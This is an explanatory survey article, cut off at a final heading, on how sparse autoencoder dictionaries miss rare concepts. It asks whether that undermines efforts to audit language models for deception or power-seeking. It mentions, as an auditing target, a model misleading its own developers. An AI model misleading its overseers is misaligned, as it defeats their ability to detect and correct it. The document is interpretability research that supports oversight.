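# Rare features in language models and whether sparse dictionaries capture safety-relevant concepts

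## Features, dictionaries and the worry about rare concepts

A large language model works with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to people when read one at a time. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to translate those numbers into terms people understand. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that represents the model's internal state as a combination of a few parts, called features, from a very large set called a dictionary. Many features have a plain meaning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and sarcasm, but also to deception, power-seeking and the production of biological weapons.

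Findings like these raise the hope that one could check a model for dangerous traits by reading through its dictionary. The worry is that the dictionary tends to miss concepts that rarely appear in text, and that something dangerous might be among them.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called an activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked with Pythia-70M, a small research model whose activations have 512 entries, compared with thousands in large models.

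A single entry, or neuron, in a language model's activations usually responds to several unrelated things, so there is seldom one entry for French and another for legal language. Most current work therefore rests on the idea that the model represents a feature of the text as a direction in the space of activations, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out at length. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries, and the more of that pattern an activation contains, the more strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if royalty and gender were separate directions that one can add and subtract.

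In symbols, if features 1, 2 and so on have directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ and are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is the sum

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \ldots$$

The computation that determines how strongly a feature is present in the text can be arbitrarily complicated. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be this simple.

The term "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but found this too broad because it would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting the term to properties that people understand seemed too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. They loosely defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this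 is slightly circular. Treating features as directions is also an idealisation. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from Goodfire, discusses curved representations, which any single direction captures only partially.

### More features than dimensions

A space with 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If features can overlap slightly, a network can represent far more of them than its activation has entries, so a complete list of features could be long. This is called superposition.

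Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When all five were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it dropped only the least important and stored the other four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five in a pentagon.

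The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. If features are rare, two neighbours seldom occur together, so interference does little harm. Rarity therefore allows a model to hold many more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of the toy network's behaviour carries over to real ones. If superposition does carry over, a model's width puts no useful limit on the number of its features, and inspecting its neurons one by one will not produce a list of them.

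### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, it might be possible to recover that set from enough activations. This is an old mathematical problem called dictionary learning. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early report from the AI company Conjecture, tested a very simple method on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. The method trains a one-layer autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with a penalty on activity in its middle layer. Cunningham and colleagues then applied the method to real language models, and Templeton and colleagues applied it to a commercial one.

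An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a value for each unit $i$ of the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned vector that determines what the unit responds to, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A unit whose value is above zero is active; it "fires". The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active units, each of which contributes its own learned direction $d_i$:

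$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many tokens:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the decoder failed to rebuild. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activity of the units and is weighted by $\lambda$. Without it, the network could rebuild the activation using a little of every unit, and no unit would mean anything in particular. The penalty multiplies each $f_i$ by $\|d_i\|$, the length of the unit's direction, because training could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A common alternative drops the penalty and enforces sparsity directly. In a TopK autoencoder, as described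 in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), the encoder keeps the K largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, using an L1 penalty. In each SAE, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The dispute about rare features is partly about what the remaining variance contains.

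### Concept, feature and latent

The loss used to train a sparse dictionary rewards good reconstruction from few active units. It does not measure whether those units are meaningful or correspond to anything in the model.

Beryllium illustrates the difference between a concept, a feature and a latent. The concept is the chemical element, which a person can recognise in a text from the word "beryllium", the phrase "element number 4", or a description of the lightest alkaline earth metal. The feature is the model's representation of that concept, presumably a direction along which activations shift when the text concerns beryllium. The latent is a unit in a dictionary that fires on such text, and ideally its direction $d_i$ lies close to the feature's direction.

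A dictionary does not always match the model's features. The model may have a beryllium direction for which the dictionary has no latent, or the only latent that fires on beryllium may fire on every light metal. One concept can also have several latents. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent for apostrophes that missed many of them, and two more that covered other contexts, one for contractions like "we'll" and one for those like "don't". Latents can also score well without corresponding to anything the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and for transformers with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so good scores alone cannot establish that the latents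 match what a trained model has learned.

Researchers do not keep to this vocabulary. Templeton and colleagues call the units of their dictionaries "features", while Peng and colleagues use the word for a single numerical value in a network's output. This inconsistency matters especially for rare concepts, because "there is no feature for X" can mean either that the model does not represent X or only that one dictionary has no latent for it.

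### Rare, silent and dead

The firing frequency of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. Some latents fire on one token in ten, and others on one in millions. Under Zipf's law, a regularity first noticed in word counts, the nth most common item occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common one. If concepts follow this law and the thousandth most common concept appears once in 10,000 tokens, then the hundred-thousandth appears once in a million and the ten-millionth once in a hundred million. Templeton and colleagues mention the law in connection with their results, but call the connection speculative.

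The long tail consists of the many features that each fire very rarely. Under Zipf's law, each tenfold range of ranks adds roughly the same number of occurrences, so the concepts ranked between one million and ten million would together occur about as often as those ranked between one thousand and ten thousand. Any long text would therefore contain many rare concepts, but hardly ever the same one twice.

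Rarity also complicates the simplest check on a dictionary, which is to see whether its latents ever fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had 34 million latents, about 12 million of them alive. These counts depend on the size of the sample. A latent that fires at random, on average once in 100 million tokens, would be counted as dead about nine times out of ten. Latents counted as dead can therefore include both those that never fire and those that respond correctly to something very rare.

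### Enumerative safety

Ordinary testing shows how a model behaves on the inputs tested, but people who worry about deception want assurance about inputs that nobody has tried. Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to get it in 2022. They wanted confidence that a model will never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", and they thought a promising tool would be the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features". With a full list of features, researchers could begin to make claims of the form "nothing in this network does such-and-such", which no number of successful tests can support. The list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

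Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, returned to the plan in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He suggested that a complete set of features might support claims about all of a model's behaviour, but called the idea vague and highly speculative. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay opposed to the plan, credits the name "enumerative safety" to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has expressed a more modest hope that looking inside models might let developers characterise what dangerous knowledge the models have. Today they can only discover by trial which prompts draw it out.

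The main objection in the hostile essay is that no feature is dangerous in itself. On this view, a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns, and the properties people fear, such as skill at hacking, belong to the behaviour of the whole system. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about the features they found, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. This objection would apply even to a complete list of features, so it is separate from the worry that the list will miss rare concepts.

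### The worry as an argument

Researchers usually state the worry in a sentence. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2025) write in *Decoding Dark Matter* that SAEs "struggle to capture rare, yet crucial concepts". Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe safety itself as "a low-frequency concept domain". The reasoning behind the worry has four premises.

1. A dictionary that anyone can afford has a latent of its own only for concepts above some frequency.
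2. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, has far more features than those above that line.
3. Some safety-critical concepts lie below the line.
4. A concept without its own latent escapes whoever relies on the dictionary.

If all four hold, failing to find signs of danger in the dictionary does not show that the model has none.

The line in the first premise is the threshold frequency, above which a concept is more likely than not to have its own latent. Templeton and colleagues found that this threshold falls as dictionaries grow, so where it lies depends partly on the budget for training the dictionary. The conclusion follows without any claim about the total number of features, because one safety-critical concept below the line is enough. The total matters for the remedy, because a somewhat larger dictionary would solve the problem if the model had only slightly more features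 than the dictionary has latents, but not if it had a thousand times more. The third premise must also assume that the model represents the concept in question, since even a perfect dictionary would miss a danger that appears nowhere in the model's activations.

How much the fourth premise matters depends on what the dictionary is for. Peng and colleagues divide the uses of SAEs into acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. They report that simpler methods have tended to outperform SAEs on known concepts in large comparisons, and that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result. An auditor who already suspects a particular danger can collect examples of it and train a detector directly on the activations, without a dictionary. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are strongest at discovery, but an auditor looking for unknown dangers can't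 train such a detector, and the list of latents doesn't show what is missing. An incomplete dictionary can still reveal many unexpected concepts, which may be enough for a researcher looking for hypotheses. It isn't enough for enumerative safety, because missing even one dangerous concept would defeat the guarantee.

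## How often a concept must occur to get its own latent

The first premise is that a dictionary of practical size has a latent of its own only for concepts above some frequency. The evidence comes mostly from one experiment, which Templeton and colleagues ran on their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They wanted to see how completely the latents covered a topic, for example whether every major city in the world had one.

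### Searching for one concept at a time

Searching 34 million latents by hand for a concept such as beryllium is impractical, so Templeton and colleagues started from the concept. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and kept the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what activates each one. A human rater counted the concept as found if at least one explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. The explanation "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but it would just barely pass if "especially" replaced "such as".

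This search found latents for only about 60% of London's 32 boroughs in the largest dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every borough when asked, and it can name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found. That seems likely, although a model could know a place without representing it as a single direction in the one layer they studied.

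The search can produce both false negatives and false positives. Up to about 300 latents are active on a typical token, and the search would have missed a latent for Hackney that ranked sixth, behind broader ones for London or local government. The rule also accepts a latent that covers only part of a concept, so one that fires only on Hackney's schools would have counted as a latent for Hackney.

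Templeton and colleagues then tested what decides whether a concept has a latent, using four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each category they took 100 to 200 concepts that varied widely in frequency and had single-word names with few other common meanings. They measured frequency by searching text similar to the dictionaries' training data for each concept's name with a space on either side.

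Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, while those it mentions rarely or not at all did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The threshold frequency was similar in all four categories, so it is unlikely to be due to something specific to chemistry or geography.

### One over the number of alive latents

In each of the three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The share of dead latents therefore matters a great deal. Taking it away from each dictionary's total gives these values:

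| Latents in total | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | once in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens |

The actual thresholds are slightly below the frequencies in the last column. At four tokens to three words, a 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, so a word at the largest dictionary's threshold appears about once in 90 novels. Most latents respond to things far more common than that. Fewer than 300 of that dictionary's 11.7 million alive latents are active on an average token, so the average alive latent fires on at most about one token in 39,000.

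The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower. If that pattern continued, reaching concepts ten times rarer would take about 26 times as many latents in total, because a growing share of them would be dead.

Templeton and colleagues also plotted the share of concepts found against their frequency. Each dictionary gives an S-shaped curve, low for rare concepts and high for common ones, when frequency is on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the frequencies by each dictionary's number of alive latents makes the three curves roughly coincide. If a concept occurs on a share $f$ of tokens and the dictionary has $N$ alive latents, then

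$$P(\text{the concept has its own latent}) \approx g(\log (N f))$$

where $g$ is the same S-shaped function for all three dictionaries and is slightly above one half when $Nf = 1$. The product $Nf$ is the number of times the concept would occur, on average, in $N$ tokens. For a concept that occurs once in five million tokens, it is about 0.2 in the smallest dictionary, 0.5 in the middle one and 2.3 in the largest. Such a concept probably has no latent in the smallest dictionary and probably has one in the largest, while the middle one could go either way.

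The first premise needs a small correction. Because the curve rises gradually, some concepts above the threshold have no latent and some below it have one. An auditor can't assume that a dictionary covers a concept just because the concept is above the threshold.

Zipf's law may explain why the threshold would be near $1/N$. If a dictionary covers the $N$ most common features, and the most common one is present on nearly every token, then by Zipf's law the rarest covered feature occurs about once in $N$ tokens. If this explanation is right, the rule depends on how often features occur in text as well as on how dictionaries learn, and it should fail for data with a different frequency distribution.

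The rule is based on three dictionaries for one layer of one model, with thresholds that span a factor of 11. Templeton and colleagues extrapolate from it to a dictionary of a billion latents, about 85 times beyond their largest one.

### Words as a stand-in for concepts

A search for "beryllium" with a space on each side misses the word when a comma or full stop follows it. It also misses "element number 4" and the element's name in other languages. This kind of search can also overcount. Templeton and colleagues mention "lead", for which the search also counts the verb.

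Searches of this kind can badly undercount mentions. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what a model knows back to its training text, compares several ways to find the documents that mention a given entity. In that comparison, searches for exact names sometimes returned fewer than ten documents for very common entities and none for moderately common ones. Counts for elements and vegetables with one unambiguous name should be more accurate, but they are probably still too low.

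If the search caught only half of all mentions, the true threshold would be twice the reported one, which would put it somewhat above one over $N$ instead of slightly below. The threshold would still be inversely proportional to the number of alive latents, provided that the search misses about the same share of common and rare names. This relationship is therefore more certain than the threshold's exact value.

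A more serious limit is that every concept in the frequency test has a one-word name, and most of the concepts that worry safety researchers do not. Text can be about deception without containing the word, as when a character hides a letter from her husband, so counting the word would underestimate how often deception occurs. A narrower concept, such as a model misleading its own developers, could be very rare even though each word in its description is common. The dictionaries have latents for some abstract concepts, including deception and secrecy, but the test does not show whether these follow the same curve as tested concepts such as beryllium and turnips.

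### The model's training text and the dictionary's

Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so a word that is rare in one is also rare in the other. A concept may lack a latent because the model barely represents it or because the dictionary's training data included too few examples of it. Templeton and colleagues say it is unclear how much each cause contributes.

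All three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so if a concept has a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the smallest, the model represents the concept and the smallest dictionary missed it. For concepts that occur between once in a million and once in 12 million tokens, a missing latent therefore often reflects a limitation of the dictionary rather than the model.

The comparison doesn't help with concepts that occur less often than the largest dictionary's threshold. The boroughs are useful here because Claude's answers give separate evidence that it knows them. If the model can hardly describe an element, it may have no feature for the dictionary to capture.

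Training length may also have affected the threshold. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for the largest dictionary by analyzing how best to divide a computing budget between more latents and more steps. The best number of steps rises with the budget, though somewhat more slowly than the best number of latents. If the largest dictionary also had the longest training, the extra text may partly explain its lower threshold. A cleaner experiment would vary only the concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text, keeping the model and dictionary size fixed.

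### Dead latents and quiet ones

The number of alive latents, on which the whole rule depends, is itself an estimate, because it depends on which latents happened to fire in the sample of 10 million tokens. If a latent fires at random on a share $p$ of tokens, the chance that it stays silent through a sample of $T$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$$

If a concept occurs once in 12 million tokens, the largest dictionary's threshold, $pT$ is 10/12, and a latent that detects it perfectly still has about a 43% chance of never firing and being counted as dead. The chance is about 3% at the middle dictionary's threshold and less than 0.01% at the smallest one's. The criterion therefore hardly affects the two smaller dictionaries, but it could distort the count for the largest.

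The problem is worse in real text because mentions of a concept tend to cluster. A document about a rare element may name it ten times, followed by many documents that don't mention it. If a latent's firings always come in groups of ten, a rate of once in 12 million tokens means one group in 120 million tokens, and the chance that the latent stays silent rises to 92%. However, a latent for an element may also fire on descriptions and translations that the word search misses, which would make it more frequent than the word count suggests and less likely to look dead.

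A longer sample would not change the measured thresholds, which come from the word counts and the human ratings. It could only raise the number of alive latents, $N$, and so lower $1/N$, the value the thresholds are compared with. In the largest dictionary, $N$ can't exceed the total of 33.6 million latents, which is 2.9 times the reported number alive. If every latent counted as dead does fire, but too rarely to appear in the sample, the largest dictionary's threshold would be nearly three times $1/N$, while the smallest one's would still be close to $1/N$, and the curves would no longer coincide.

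That extreme is unlikely. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, which suggests they saw many of them as failures of training. But the close overlap of the three curves may partly reflect the use of a 10-million-token sample. A sample of about 35 million tokens would catch 95% of latents that fire at random, on average once every 11.7 million tokens.

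Other groups define inactive latents differently, so their counts need adjusting before they fit the rule. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also uses 10 million tokens, but applies the limit during training, when latents that have not fired for that long get extra updates to revive them. The paper describes one firing in 10 million tokens as, in some sense, the minimum frequency for its latents. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on the open model Llama-3.1-8B and called a latent inactive if it did not fire within 100,000 tokens. They considered about 10% inactive latents satisfactory. Their criterion would count a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens as inactive more than 99% of the time.

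### Tests on open models and artificial data

No one appears to have published a repeat of the threshold experiment on an open model in 2025 or 2026, but researchers treat its main lesson as settled. For example, the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) lists coverage as a separate source of failure because training recovers extremely rare concepts less reliably than concepts that occur repeatedly.

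Two isolated cases fit the same pattern, though they are weak evidence of where a threshold lies. He and colleagues found a latent for Brexit in a dictionary with 128,000 latents, while the closest match in the smaller dictionaries was a broad latent for historical movements. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used bird photographs, found no separate latent for purple underparts and attributes this to the small number of purple birds.

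The bird study also found that untrained dictionaries scored higher at matching concepts as they grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because more latents give more chances of a lucky match. This casts doubt on any comparison between dictionaries of different sizes. Templeton and colleagues describe no comparison with an untrained dictionary, but their method is less exposed to this problem. The rater read five explanations per concept whatever the dictionary's size, and an untrained latent is unlikely to get an explanation that singles out beryllium.

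Artificial data allow a stricter test, since the researchers know every true feature and its frequency. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built each activation from about 20 of 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. When every feature occurred equally often, in one sample in 160, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When the frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 316,000, it recovered only 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Both cases used the same number of features and latents, so the unequal frequencies must account for the loss.

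For 3,200 alive latents, the Claude rule gives a threshold frequency of about one in 3,200. About 54% of the artificial features are more common than that, which is fairly close to the 43% recovered. If the TopK autoencoder had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, its cutoff would have been about one in 1,100, roughly three times the rule's threshold.

The other three designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 7–9%, which would put the cutoff near one in 35, about 90 times the rule's value. But these designs also did very badly when all features were equally common, with one closely matching just 3 of the 3,200, so rarity can't be the whole reason they failed. A threshold measured for one kind of autoencoder also may not hold for another, and none of the four designs is the one Templeton and colleagues used.

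A second set of artificial data shows that the rule can't be general. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a benchmark with 16,384 known features and recommends testing dictionaries of 4,096 latents on it. The rarest feature has a frequency of about one in 2,000. The rule would put the threshold at about one in 4,096, so every feature should be more likely than not to have its own latent. But with 4,096 latents, at most a quarter of the features can have their own. The rule fails here because frequencies in the benchmark fall off more slowly than under Zipf's law, so there are far more fairly common features than latents. Whether the rule holds for a real model therefore depends on how that model's feature frequencies are distributed, which nobody can observe directly.

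Chance also affects which concepts get a latent. Templeton and colleagues trained one dictionary of each size, but two dictionaries that start from different random numbers learn partly different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) examines this in Pythia-160M, a small open model. In one comparison, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of the dictionaries, and the overlap shrank as dictionaries grew. Many of the unshared latents fired more often than the shared ones.

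How often a latent fires is a poor guide to whether it will reappear in another training run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well statistics separate the latents that recur from those that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Firing frequency alone scored 0.61, and six statistics together scored 0.87. This is consistent with the Claude result, which concerns how often concepts occur, not how often latents fire. A concept can have a latent in every run even if the latents differ in detail. Still, a second dictionary of the same size would probably cover a somewhat different set of concepts near the threshold, even if its overall curve looked the same.

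The materials exist for a proper repeat, which would need an open model with public training text so that anyone could count how often a concept occurred in the training data of the model and of the dictionary. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of the open model OLMo-2-13B. These counts follow Zipf's law with a long tail. There are also better ways to count than a search between spaces. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Pile, the public collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained, and counts mentions of an entity under all its linked names separately from mentions under one particular name.

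The main obstacle to repeating the test would be dictionary size. The Pythia-160M dictionaries mostly have 32,768 latents, so even if all were alive, the rule would put the threshold near one in 33,000 tokens. The test would then cover concepts about 350 times more common than those at the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary.

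## Why dictionary training passes over rare features

Dictionaries miss rare features mainly because they have a limited number of latents, and common concepts can take up almost any number of them. The very rarest features also appear too seldom in the training text for a latent to learn them. The sparsity penalty on active units doesn't explain the threshold, since a short calculation shows that the penalty alone doesn't drive out latents that are seldom useful.

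### What a latent for a rare feature saves

Suppose a feature is present on a share $p$ of tokens, adds its direction to the activation with strength $a$ on each of them, and overlaps with no other feature. If the dictionary has no latent for this feature, the reconstruction leaves out its contribution, so the loss on each of those tokens rises by $a^2$.

Now suppose the feature has its own latent, with a matching direction of length 1 and a value $f$ whenever the feature is present. The feature's contribution to the loss becomes

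$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

This sum of remaining error and L1 penalty is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, slightly below the true strength, because a small underestimate costs less in error than it saves in penalty. At that value the contribution is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Subtracting this from $a^2$ leaves $(a - \lambda/2)^2$, and since the feature is present on a share $p$ of tokens, the latent lowers the average loss by

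$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2 \text{ per token}$$

This holds if $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. For a weaker feature, the best value of $f$ is zero, so a latent would not reduce the loss.

Frequency multiplies the whole expression. A latent incurs the penalty only on tokens where it fires, so a feature that is a thousand times rarer brings a thousandth of the benefit and a thousandth of the penalty. Rarity therefore shrinks the net benefit but never makes it negative. With unlimited latents and unlimited text, giving every sufficiently strong feature its own latent would improve the training objective, however rare the feature.

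Other ways of enforcing sparsity lead to the same result, because $p$ again multiplies both the amount a latent takes off the loss and the amount it adds. In a TopK autoencoder, the new latent takes one of the K places on each token where it fires. If it displaces a latent that was contributing a strength of $c$, the loss falls by roughly $p(a^2 - c^2)$. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes from Anthropic, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) use a penalty that levels off as a latent's value grows, so a latent adds a roughly fixed amount to the loss on each token where it is strongly active.

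### Competition for latents

Suppose one concept occurs on one token in 10,000 ($p = 10^{-4}$) and another on one in 100 million ($p = 10^{-8}$), both with strength $a = 2$, and let $\lambda = 1$. A latent for either concept lowers the loss by $1.5^2 = 2.25$ each time the concept occurs. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is $2.25 \times 10^{-4}$ for the common concept and $2.25 \times 10^{-8}$ for the rare one. If only one latent is available, giving it to the common concept lowers the loss 10,000 times as much as giving it to the rare one.

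In practice the common concept probably already has a latent, so the choice is between giving it a second latent and giving the rare concept its first. Suppose the common concept is a city, and text about it is split equally between tourism and local government. Both kinds of text have strength 2 along the city's direction. One kind also has strength 0.5 along a second, perpendicular direction, and the other has strength −0.5. A single latent for the city captures what the two kinds share but misses the difference between them.

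Two latents, one for each variety, can capture both parts. Each variety has a total strength of $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 2.06$, so each occurrence now saves $(2.06 - 0.5)^2 \approx 2.44$ instead of 2.25. The second latent gains about 0.19 per occurrence, or $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ per token. This is more than 800 times what the rare concept's first latent would gain, even though the two kinds of text about the city differ only slightly. Researchers call it feature splitting when several narrower latents replace a broad one.

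Each further split of the same concept tends to gain less, so splitting does not use up latents forever. In a dictionary of a given size, there is some least useful latent, whose removal would raise the loss by an amount $m$ per token. A missing feature is worth a latent only if its saving exceeds $m$, which means that its frequency must exceed

$$p^* = \frac{m}{(a - \lambda/2)^2}$$

This would explain why there is a threshold frequency and why it falls as dictionaries grow. Each additional latent has a less valuable use, which lowers $m$ and therefore $p^*$. The formula also implies that strong features can be rarer than weak ones and still get a latent. Doubling $a - \lambda/2$ cuts the required frequency to a quarter. These differences in strength could be one reason why the curve that Templeton and colleagues measured rises gradually instead of jumping at a fixed frequency.

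The calculation assumes that training finds the best use of every latent, which it may not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK dictionary with only 80 latents on artificial data containing 800 features. The features were split into ten groups of 80, with group frequencies that followed Zipf's law. The number of latents each group received was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the least common, which occurs a tenth as often, gets one or two. Dividing the latents in proportion to frequency would have given them 27 and 3.

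Rare groups thus got a smaller share of the latents than their share of the data. Because the most common group still had fewer latents than features, the experiment doesn't show a common feature taking a second latent before a rare one gets its first. The exponent of 1.4 comes from one artificial setup and may not hold elsewhere.

### Too few examples

A larger dictionary reduces the competition, but a latent also needs examples to learn from. A feature with $p = 10^{-9}$ appears about ten times in a training run of 10 billion tokens. With the 32,768-token batches that Conerly and colleagues use, such a run has about 305,000 steps, and only about ten of them contain data that could move a latent towards the feature. Mentions of a rare concept tend to cluster, so all ten could come from one document, and a latent might then learn the peculiarities of that document instead of the concept.

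Competition for latents probably explains the threshold better than a lack of examples does. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. If its threshold is also near one over the number of latents, a feature at the threshold occurred roughly 2,500 times during training, which seems like enough to learn a direction. A lack of examples would matter more for rarer features.

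That could change as dictionaries grow. OpenAI found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. Ten times as many latents would then need only four to four and a half times as many tokens. If the threshold also fell tenfold, a feature at the new threshold would occur less than half as many times during training as one at the old threshold did. OpenAI also notes that the trend must eventually break, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would otherwise approach zero.

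Convergence in that measurement means that the reconstruction error has settled, which can happen long before the individual latents settle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. The comparison covered three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and four types of autoencoder. Reconstruction was often close to the reference with far less data. Several other standard scores did not improve steadily with more data, and some were better at the smaller budgets.

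The latents themselves were much slower to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as matching one in the reference only if its encoder vector and decoder direction both had that same latent as their closest match, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they coincide. For BatchTopK dictionaries, which keep the largest values across a whole batch of tokens instead of token by token, the share of latents that matched was 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For standard ReLU dictionaries, it rose from 28% to 47%. Both results are for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

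In one loosely matched pair, the small-data latent responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, both latents responded to comparatives such as "more than".

Even two full runs from different random starts would not match perfectly, so the 29% should be compared with a ceiling below 100%. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents also have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely by chance, and it suggests that the runs began from the same random weights, which would raise the agreement. Their main results don't sort latents by frequency, so they don't establish that the latents that settle late are the rare ones. That would make sense, though, because a feature that occurs once in a million tokens turns up about five times in 5 million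 activations and 500 times in 500 million.

Song and colleagues sorted latents by frequency. They trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M activations from 500 million tokens, each starting from different random weights. They then matched the latents of two runs one to one and measured how similar the paired directions were.

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Mean cosine similarity between runs |
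|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

At these rates, a latent in the top row fired between about 50 and 1,200 times in 500 million tokens. The average similarity of these latents across runs, 0.51, is well above chance in a space of 768 dimensions, but two latents this similar often have different meanings. When a language model rated how alike the explanations of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1 on average, compared with 8.3 for pairs above 0.58.

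Individual values vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3 in the two rarest groups. Many rare latents therefore recur almost exactly, while others have no real counterpart. This fits the earlier finding that firing frequency alone poorly predicts whether a particular latent will recur. The table also doesn't show whether an unstable rare latent differs between runs because its feature had too few examples or because the latent never corresponded to a feature.

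### How latents die

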